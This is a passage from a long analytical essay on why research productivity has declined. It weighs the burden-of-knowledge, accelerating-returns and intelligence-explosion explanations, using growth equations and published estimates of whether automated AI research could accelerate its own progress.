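The age figures are the least reliable of these. Jones found a match on the website for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those he found were not a random sample. People who first appeared in the records after 35 also showed no upward trend. Team size is easier to measure, though cheaper communication could also enlarge teams. The burden of knowledge has the advantage of explaining all three trends.

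Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Fields with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but surprisingly, people in those fields did not start inventing later. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field demanded more years of study for the same income, people would avoid it until the income rose. Total training therefore ends up about equal across fields, and inventors in fields with more knowledge learn a smaller share of it.

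*Age and Great Invention* (Benjamin Jones, 2010), a later study of great inventors and scientists, found that the average age at which people produce notable work had risen over the past century, and that the productive part of their lives was getting shorter. The loss of those early years is especially serious if raw ability is highest in youth.

Patents in 1999 had about 35% more inventors each than in 1975. Jones attributes this increase to the limit on how much one person can learn, although in research spending data it would appear as a need for more researchers and longer training. In his model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a shrinking supply of easy discoveries, so a higher β in the idea production function can represent either. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is therefore consistent with both explanations.

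Thorstad accepts that artificial systems are good at maintaining large stocks of knowledge, and so could remove one cause of the decline. But he considers the exhaustion of easy discoveries a feature of the problems themselves, which any researcher would face. Even a machine that had mastered every field would have only the harder discoveries left to make.

### Groups, written knowledge and steps that do not divide

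No important technology today depends on what one mind can hold, which is a good reply to the whole argument that human cognitive capacity is the limit. Benjamin Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the inspiration and Stan Mazor joined him. Neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did. Together they built something none could have built alone, using books and tools that many thousands of other people had made. Human brains have changed little since long before writing, and in that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Larger populations and better ways of keeping and sharing knowledge must account for most of the difference.

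Vinge also thought that computer networks and their users might together become a superhuman intelligence, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The economist Robin Hanson, one of Chalmers's commentators, argued that cultural development and rising IQ scores would eventually raise human intelligence to the level Chalmers expected machines to reach. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect cultural development to produce a gain as large as the difference between a mouse and a person within centuries.

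A larger population also has more exceptional people, which adds some capacity, but very slowly. If ability follows a bell curve, the ablest of a billion people would have an IQ of roughly 190, and the ablest of ten billion roughly 195, though no test is reliable that far out. Finding talented people who never got the chance to do research would help more, but it would not produce anyone above the human range.

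Those who blame cognitive capacity answer that some steps cannot be divided among people. Ten people can share out a set of experiments, but they cannot share out an idea that depends on seeing how several difficult things fit together. The microprocessor partly supports this, since three people did the work, but they could share it out only after one person had the inspiration. Yudkowsky cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who in 1999 beat a team of thousands of people voting on each move over the internet. The match shows that many people's abilities can combine poorly, but not that they have to, because voting is a crude way to organise thinking and a research group with a leader and months to argue would surely waste less of its members' ability.

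The distinction between more researchers and more capable ones might also matter less if the numbers are large enough. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He would place it many levels above people even if it never had a thought that a human genius couldn't have. The case that cognitive capacity is the limit is therefore most persuasive for steps that no human mind could take, however much time and however many colleagues it had. Nobody has confirmed an example of such a step in science, and it is hard to see how people could recognise one before something other than a human had taken it.

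### Observations that would separate the two diagnoses

Simultaneous discoveries weaken the case that human cognitive capacity is the limit, because they suggest that minds capable of making them were not so scarce. In 1936, for example, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. The case would be stronger if the ingredients of a discovery often sat in print for decades, in fields with plenty of money and researchers, until one unusual person combined them.

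Tools that help people learn could provide a more direct test of the burden of knowledge. Suppose AI assistants make it much easier to use results from an unfamiliar field. If patent teams then shrink and inventors start younger, the limit was how much one person could learn, and the assistants relieved it without making anyone smarter. If neither changes, something else probably explains the size of teams and the age at which inventors start.

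AI systems also allow an experiment that nobody can do with people, because people can't be copied exactly or given abilities beyond the human range. A laboratory could give the same hard problems to thousands of copies of a weaker model and to a few copies of a stronger one. Both groups would get the same total compute, and both models would have the same training data, so that the stronger model's advantage isn't merely extra knowledge. Numbers can replace capacity in that kind of work if the weaker copies, properly organised, catch up as their number grows, but not if their results level off well below the stronger model's.

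Mathematics is a good field for testing both diagnoses because it needs little equipment, but what an AI result there implies depends on why the problem had stayed open. If few people had tried the problem, that suggests there were too few mathematicians. If many able people had worked on it for decades but can easily follow the machine's proof, the difficulty lay in finding the argument, and a larger human search might have found it too. The evidence for a limit of the human mind would be much stronger if computers could verify a proof line by line but the best mathematicians still could not understand it after years of trying.

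## The accelerating-returns reply: progress pays for further progress

The previous two diagnoses treat money, researchers and human ability as supplies that research draws on and may exhaust. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sees them as products of technology too. Each advance provides better tools for the next, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and people to improve it. If he is right, progress keeps research effort growing, so it makes little sense to ask what will happen when that growth stops.

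### Two feedback loops

In the familiar loop through tools, engineers use computers to design better computers, which then help them design the next ones. Kurzweil considers this a general feature of both biological and technological evolution. Progress with any particular method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method reaches its limits. He expects a new method to take over each time and keep the overall trend exponential.

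The loop through resources bears more directly on money and staff. One of Kurzweil's companies sold speech-recognition software. Each more intelligent version was worth more to customers, so sales rose. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the price of the latest, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. A few competitors that fell behind went out of business. Progress brought in money, and competition gave the company a strong reason to spend it on more progress.

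Kurzweil makes a similar point about people. Over 120 years, US spending per school pupil rose tenfold and the number of college students rose a hundredfold. A much poorer country could not have spared so many young people from work. Funding and personnel are therefore results of progress as well as causes of it.

Kurzweil thinks the rate of progress keeps rising, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure is hard to test because progress in general has no unit. His most detailed argument is about computing, where progress can be measured.

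### The computing example, step by step

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers, the earliest of which was used in the 1890 American census. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five technologies in turn, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so Moore's law covers only the last part of the trend.

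His explanation is a small set of equations, which are easiest to follow in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the c's are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Combining these relationships gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are the constants of proportionality. This loop through tools produces ordinary exponential growth, in which knowledge increases by the same percentage every year.

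Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. New knowledge now depends on total computing power, the power per dollar times the dollars:

dW/dt = c₂NV

growth rate of W = c₁c₂N

The growth rate now rises with spending. Suppose knowledge starts out doubling every three years. With constant spending, it multiplies about 100-fold in 20 years. If spending doubles every ten years, the doubling time falls to 18 months by year 10 and nine months by year 20, and knowledge multiplies about 22,000-fold over the same 20 years. This is what Kurzweil means by a second level of exponential growth.

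With N as research effort, this is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, so improvements never get harder to find. The same equation can also describe research done by computers, with effort measured as total computing power, N × V, and β equal to 1. Each doubling of knowledge then halves the growth that a given amount of computing yields, but it also doubles the computing that a dollar buys, so the two effects cancel exactly. If β were any higher, progress on a constant budget would slow down. Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because separate innovations usually multiply one another's effects, but his equations assume the exact balance at which progress neither slows nor speeds up, and they don't include researchers.

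Kurzweil's thesis is that progress attracts resources, but his equations also just have spending, N, grow with time. If spending depended on technology instead, growth could be far more extreme. For example, if spending rose by only 10% each time computing power per dollar doubled, every doubling would take less time than the last. Starting from a three-year doubling, knowledge would become infinite after about 31 years. Kurzweil points out that equations of this general type reach infinity in a finite time, which he finds hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He prefers a weaker feedback, based on the logarithm of knowledge, which gives double exponential growth and matches his data. Choosing the feedback this way is reasonable when building a model, but the same data then can't be independent evidence that the feedback exists.

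Later data are a better test. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century implied that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his 2005 estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for about $1,600 in late 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit calculations per second. Per dollar, that is roughly 200 times less than the curve implied. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI systems can use narrows the gap but does not close it. Computing kept getting much cheaper, but the second level of exponential growth has not continued as he expected.

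### When progress brings in money and people

A technology that improves does not always attract more spending. When its price halves, people spend more on it only if they buy more than twice as much. This happened with computers, but people would not eat twice as much bread if its price halved.

The supply of people is a harder problem for Kurzweil, because progress can pay for more researchers without supplying more people to hire. A richer economy can send more of its young people to college and into research, but in Charles Jones's account only population growth can keep adding researchers indefinitely. More wealth does not seem to bring more births, and in most rich countries birth rates are too low to maintain the population without immigration.

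Kurzweil answers that researchers will not remain ordinary people. He concedes that unenhanced humans will eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up with progress. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still. In the long run, his reply therefore depends on machines that think, and growing budgets are only a means of developing them.

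### Innovations per person

If each advance makes the next one easier, the average person should produce more innovations as technology improves. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) found the opposite in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*. From a published list of important events in the history of science and technology, he counted 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number per year by the world's population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. American patents per person peaked in 1916. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit, the point beyond which advances are physically possible but not worth their cost, and would reach 95% in 2038.

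Huebner's 85% figure depends heavily on the curve he chose. He assumed that innovation per head follows a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, so once the peak is well in the past, most innovations must be too. But innovation per head could equally fall because ideas were getting harder to find, even with no limit on the total number of innovations. Huebner also notes that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than innovation did. His data therefore look much like the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. This pattern is compatible with Kurzweil's resource loop, which requires only that the total keep rising, but it is harder to reconcile with the loop through tools.

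Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objects that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, dividing the number of innovations by the whole population exaggerates the decline. Huebner knew of a version of this problem, which is one reason he also looked at American patents.

John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, also disputed the patent evidence. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, he pointed out that American patents per head had recovered to 95% of their peak in the newest figures. He also argued that much recent progress goes unnoticed because it becomes part of everyday life. Huebner thought his list, if anything, overstated the progress of recent decades. It includes 37 events from space shuttle missions, most of which one could call minor improvements on the first.

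Patent counts do not settle this, because changes in the law affect how many people file. Lists of great events have their own bias, since historians may need time to recognise what mattered. Huebner's list does have some support from another source. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a 2012 study by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Both rely on judgements of importance, though, so they could share the same mistake.

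### S-curves and where they level off

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve rather than an exponential one. On a logistic curve, the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth left before a ceiling. Early on, the growth left hardly changes, so the curve looks exponential. Modis calculates that the two curves differ by 15% only when growth has reached about 13% of the ceiling. A trend could therefore look exponential for a century and still have only about a sevenfold increase left.

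Kurzweil agrees that each method follows an S-curve, but thinks that a new one begins whenever the old one flattens. Modis replies that the whole series of curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Progress surely will flatten eventually, and Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a limit, though he expects that limit to become important only in a couple of centuries. So they mainly disagree about how high the limit is, and the early part of a curve gives very little evidence about that.

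Both men's forecasts had this problem. In 2005, Modis calculated that internet use had levelled off in the United States at 72% of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He did not expect the second ceiling to last forever, but both were far too low. More than nine in ten Americans are now online, as are well over half of people elsewhere. On the other hand, Modis worked out that if change had continued on its exponential path, 2025 alone would have seen more milestone events than the whole twentieth century. People can disagree about what counts as a milestone, but it is hard to believe any sensible list would include that many from 2025.

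### The complexity brake

In their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil that faster computers alone would not match the human mind, because someone would also have to write the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three routes they considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" instead. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

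This is the claim that β is above zero, applied to one science. Better tools could in principle outweigh it. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, written partly to answer the objection that the brain is too complicated. One of his arguments is that the genome holds far less information than the brain's connections do, so much of the brain's structure must be simpler patterns repeated many times. He also relied on improving instruments. When the Human Genome Project began, critics said it would take thousands of years at the speed then possible, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

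People can read a genome without understanding it, so this example doesn't really answer Allen and Greaves. A better answer is that the understanding may be unnecessary. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) made this point about brain scans, which might let people simulate systems they do not understand. Engineers got furthest by building AI systems from scratch. They trained today's systems on enormous quantities of text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still cannot fully explain how the systems work. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but it was a much weaker obstacle to AI than Allen and Greaves supposed.

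### Exponential effort and linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet accepts most of Kurzweil's claims about causes, including that discoveries supply tools and understanding for later research. But he thinks research also gets harder, which cancels out both this help and the growth in resources, so that progress is only linear. In computing, for example, he says machines in 2012 were about a million times faster than in 1960, but judges that the algorithms available to programmers were only a few times better.

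Kurzweil and Chollet disagree partly because they measure different things. Kurzweil counts calculations per dollar, and Chollet tries to judge understanding. A millionfold increase in speed is about twenty doublings. If each doubling adds about as much usefulness as the last, usefulness rises in a straight line while speed rises exponentially. American income per person grew by a steady percentage while research effort rose exponentially. Income therefore grew faster than Chollet's straight line, but its growth rate did not rise as Kurzweil expects.

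Chollet's article also models a self-improving AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster at research but adds less knowledge than the last. If each adds half as much as the one before, the AI's total knowledge never exceeds twice what the first discovery added. Because its speed depends on what it knows, its speed levels off too. Discoveries then arrive at a steady pace but keep shrinking, so progress slows toward zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could at best keep progress linear, unless they grew unusually fast.

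The result follows mainly from Chollet's assumption that there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence. If the AI kept getting faster, it would reach that limit sooner. He allows that progress might be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained. For predicting what machines could do over the next few decades, that period could matter more than the general result, and nobody can tell from his model how long it would last.

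### Chip design as a precedent

Computer chips are a good test of these arguments, because computers have helped design their successors for decades. In a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, designers specified some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve intermediate levels of the design automatically. Engineers could lay out Intel's first microprocessor by hand in 1971 because it had only 2,300 transistors, but no team could lay out a chip with billions of transistors that way.

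Both of Kurzweil's loops operated in the chip industry. Better chips sold in far greater numbers, and the revenue paid for more research. Design tools also did a growing amount of the work. Chip density rose roughly a millionfold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose about 18-fold, so density per researcher rose more than 50,000-fold. Much of that increase came from smaller transistors, not only from better design tools.

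But density kept doubling about every two years. If we use researchers as a rough stand-in for the resources in Kurzweil's second equation, 18 times as many researchers should have made density grow 18 times as fast.

Software took over some tasks much more than others. Once engineers had described what a circuit should do, programs could arrange its parts and check many of the connections. People still had to decide what to build, work out why a design failed, and find ways to make smaller transistors, which depends on new materials, new machinery and long factory trials. As an invented example, if software removed 90% of the human work on a chip and the remaining work doubled with each generation, the staff would return to its original size after a little over three generations, which is less than seven years at the pace of Moore's law. The industry would then need another large round of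 automation just to keep its staff from growing further.

Nobody knows how many people chipmakers would have needed without the design tools, so it is hard to tell how much the tools helped. The 18-fold increase probably also understates how much harder the research became. Research spending includes what companies paid for computers and design software, but does not account for how much more computers and software of the same price could do each year. If those improvements counted as research effort, effort would have risen by much more than 18-fold for the same progress, and the β for chips would be higher than the 0.2 calculated from spending.

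The need for more staff is also to be expected when software does only part of the job. No machine able to do all the remaining tasks has ever worked on chips, so the precedent does not show that such a machine would also need a growing human staff. It is stronger evidence that better tools alone will not free a technology from its dependence on people.

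## The intelligence-explosion reply: machines supply the researchers

Design software took over much of the work of laying out chips, but people still did the rest, and the industry kept hiring. The intelligence-explosion reply starts from a machine that could do all of the research. Research effort would depend on how many of these machines were running and how capable they were, and both would rise as the machines improved their own design. On this view, a shortage of researchers limits progress only while researchers have to be people.

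### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the idea its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to make another invention.

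I. J. Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion was too strong. Each machine might design a better one but take longer to do so than the machine before it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns the size of each improvement, but an explosion also depends on how long each improvement takes.

This reply also differs from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky once asked him why his chart of computing power continued on the same trend even after a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought progress should instead rise above the trend, because Moore's law reflects how quickly human engineers solved a series of problems, and much faster engineers should solve the next ones sooner.

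### Researchers made of software

If the researchers are programs, better software increases research effort almost immediately. A new version that needs half the computing power for the same work lets a company run twice as many copies on the machines it already has. A new version might instead make each copy a better researcher. Neither improvement requires a new chip factory, which is why most recent work concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up while the stock of computers stays the same.

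The workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also counts all the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models, much of which now serves customers.

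A jump of that size would, on its own, speed up progress enormously but only temporarily. Progress would keep accelerating only if the improvements the machines find enlarge the workforce faster than further improvements get harder to find.

### The threshold

Let A be the quality of AI software, and hold the number of computers fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A, so R = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

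growth rate of A = θ · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = θk^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the machine workforce, which multiplies growth by 2^λ, and makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides growth by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, then λ−β is 0.2 and r is about 1.33. Each doubling makes growth 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 5.8 years. Because the times shrink by a constant ratio, any number of doublings would fit within about 7.7 years. According to the equation, the software becomes infinitely good at that point. In practice, some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the process earlier.

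With the two values swapped, λ−β is −0.2 and r is 0.75. Each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, but the software still doubles ten times in about 20 years, becoming a thousand times better with no more computers or people. With the same β of 0.8 and the same progress in the first year, a human research force of constant size would need about 340 years for those ten doublings. So automated research could relieve most of the shortage of researchers even if r were well below 1 and no explosion followed.

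### Why past progress needed more and more people

The historical record seems to count against an intelligence explosion. If progress in chips and most other fields has needed ever more researchers, self-improving machines might face the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky answers that those researchers' brains did not improve. People put the gains from farming, science and computing into larger populations and better tools, but could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic way they think. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects it to improve much faster than human technology did.

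This is a good reason not to project the human record directly onto machines, but it does not remove diminishing returns. In the equation, better researchers make R rise with A but do not change β. Growth then depends on A^(λ−β) instead of A^(−β), so the reply works only if λ is larger than β.

Yudkowsky illustrates his point with computer speeds that double every 18 months while the researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on the computers themselves, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He does not offer this as a forecast, and it leaves out the growth in the number of chip researchers. Including this growth, with λ = 1 and the β of 0.2 calculated for chips, makes each doubling take 0.57 times as long as the last and raises the total only from 36 months to about 42. With the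 β of 2.6 for the whole American economy, however, each doubling would take three times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore persuasive for technologies like chip density and much weaker for technology in general. Even for chips, the calculation assumes that new factories take no time to build.

An older forum post, *Why AI may not foom*, objects instead that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would improve itself only as fast as they improve AI. If it were the product of 80 years of research, one more year would add about one eightieth, and its quality would take more than 50 years to double. The reasoning about the starting speed is sound, but that speed is now much higher. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months.

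### Estimates of r

Researchers have mostly tested whether r is above 1 by looking at how software improved while people were doing the research. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. If software doubled in quality every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the rate of software improvement with the growth of research effort in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. In their model, the first systems able to do all AI research might then produce far more advanced ones within months on the same computers.

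In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third, which is the only range entirely above 1.

Chan and his co-authors use the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast an explosion might be. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. If nothing else intervened, the equation would reach infinity about two months later. The calculation starts from the current pace, though, and a workforce of millions of machine researchers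 might well start faster.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas models of research usually assume that λ is at most 1. One likely explanation is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the additional computers. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem, which would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of computers. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months, rather than 17, to become ten times as fast.

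The count of researchers is another weak point. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a subfield, but much of the subfield's progress may come from people outside it, which could bias r in either direction. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the number of copies they can run depends on how efficiently each copy runs.

Some omissions probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better ways for it to use tools. They also count a more able system as a larger number of ordinary ones. If limited human cognitive capacity slows progress, as some people argue, a gain in ability would be worth more than these estimates assume.

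It is hard to say whether these errors make the estimates too high or too low overall, and the doubts Erdil and colleagues raised about measures of research effort apply here too. The estimates make an r above 1 plausible, but they would not be very surprising even if the true value were 0.8.

### Full and partial automation

All these calculations assume that machines do every part of AI research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens before that point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production and research consist of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so as the automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones limit the speed of progress. For example, a laboratory that can write code for almost nothing still has to choose its experiments and interpret the results.

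If machines take over only a fixed share of research tasks, research speeds up for a while, but the number of people eventually limits it again. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, automation can sustain steady growth even when the number of researchers does not grow. If machines take over every task, the number of people no longer limits research, and growth can keep accelerating if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

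Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this model to AI research. His version shows how much the last human tasks matter. Suppose that machines do their share of the work instantly and for free. The most research that a fixed human staff can then produce is:

maximum research effort = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The gain from automating research depends on the share of tasks that machines can do and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61. At that value, with half the tasks automated, the human researchers could achieve at most about six times as much as before. The maximum rises to roughly 370 times with 90% automated and to over 100,000 times with 99%. If tasks could not replace one another at all, the three figures would be only 2, 10 and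 100.

Those are ceilings, and reaching them takes an enormous amount of machine labour. Tadepalli's main point is therefore that both *capability* and *efficiency* have to keep improving. Capability is his term for the share of research tasks that machines can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, so rising efficiency acts like a growing population of machine researchers.

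Efficiency cannot make up for a lack of capability, because a billion copies that cannot choose a good experiment still have to wait for someone who can. If the machines are capable but inefficient, the available computing power limits how much work they can do. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough computers for the equivalent of 9,000 more never gets more than 10,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks the machines learn to do.

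Each of the two has its own threshold:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When technology improves by 1%, the work done per unit of computing power rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns from efficiency and from automation are both above 1, and the lower return determines the pace. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as the earlier one, r above 1. An explosion requires the human share of tasks to shrink fast enough, but it does not require full automation, since machines never do quite every task in this model.

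Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80%. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten.

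The capability figure is well away from 1, but the evidence for it is indirect. Tadepalli derives it from the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, and it has doubled every four to seven months. To turn this into a share of research tasks, he has to assume how many tasks there are of each length. METR's tasks also have known human completion times, and they may not much resemble some of the hardest parts of research, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could become the scarce input instead.

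So the 49% is best read as what follows from recent trends if machine thinking is the only scarce input. Under that assumption, Tadepalli's result usefully corrects the simple threshold, because in it the cost of running machine researchers matters as much as what they can do.

### Feedback across several technologies

AI can enlarge its own workforce by improving software, by helping to design better chips, and by making the economy more productive, since the additional output can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one technology makes research in the others more productive. The notes to a podcast about this work, *Will AI transform economic growth?*, list its three reinforcing loops as software quality, hardware quality and general technological progress.

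Improving software and hardware together can accelerate progress even when improving either one alone would not. In a simplified case, research effort is proportional to software quality times hardware quality, and that effort goes into improving both. If the returns are 0.75 for software and 0.6 for hardware, progress in either one slows down when the other stays fixed. When both improve, each increases the research effort available to improve the other, and progress accelerates if the two returns add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 1.35, so progress accelerates.

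Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological loops and the economic one are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This holds even if people still have to do some tasks, as long as automation spreads fast enough. These results matter for the money limit in particular, because the model includes a version of Kurzweil's loop through resources.

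Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers acceleration more likely still when all three work together. The odds are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. They rise as the loops get slower, so chip production, the loop most likely to sustain acceleration, is also the least likely to produce sudden change. A company can put a software improvement to use within days, but more chips require factories and power stations, which take years to build.

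### How long each round takes

The threshold equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small advance immediately helped to find the next. But AI systems arrive in generations, and training a new one can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that this "generation time" largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

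Unless a single round of improvement could achieve an infinite gain, growth can become infinite in a finite time only through infinitely many rounds. Those rounds cannot fit into a finite time if each takes at least a fixed amount of time, however large the gains become. Progress could still be extremely fast, but Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the rounds.

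In the earlier example with λ−β = 0.2 and a first doubling of one year, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If no doubling could be quicker than that, the software would keep doubling every three months from then on. It would already be a thousand times better than at the start. The generation time therefore prevents infinite progress in a finite time, but still allows most of what people hope for or fear from an intelligence explosion.

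Developers may also be able to shorten the rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using training methods that reach a given level of ability with less work. Chan and colleagues mention both options but say it is unclear how far either can go.

Ord also shows that the usual equation leaves out a possibility. Because it raises A to a fixed power, growth is either exponential or slower, or it accelerates to infinity at a definite date. If A instead increases at a rate proportional to A · log(A), each doubling is still quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. It grows as a double exponential, like computing in the model that Kurzweil prefers. Starting from 2, it passes 160 after two units of time, a million after three and 10 quadrillion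 after four.

This means that evidence of acceleration would not be enough to put a date on a singularity. It does not make an explosion more or less likely, because nobody knows which equation describes AI research. Ord also points out that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of machine labour, since A stands for efficiency. Systems that also became more intelligent might improve faster, and he considers the lack of models of this an important gap.

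### Who expects an intelligence explosion

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of those worried about automated AI research were evidently unsure that it would lead to an explosion.

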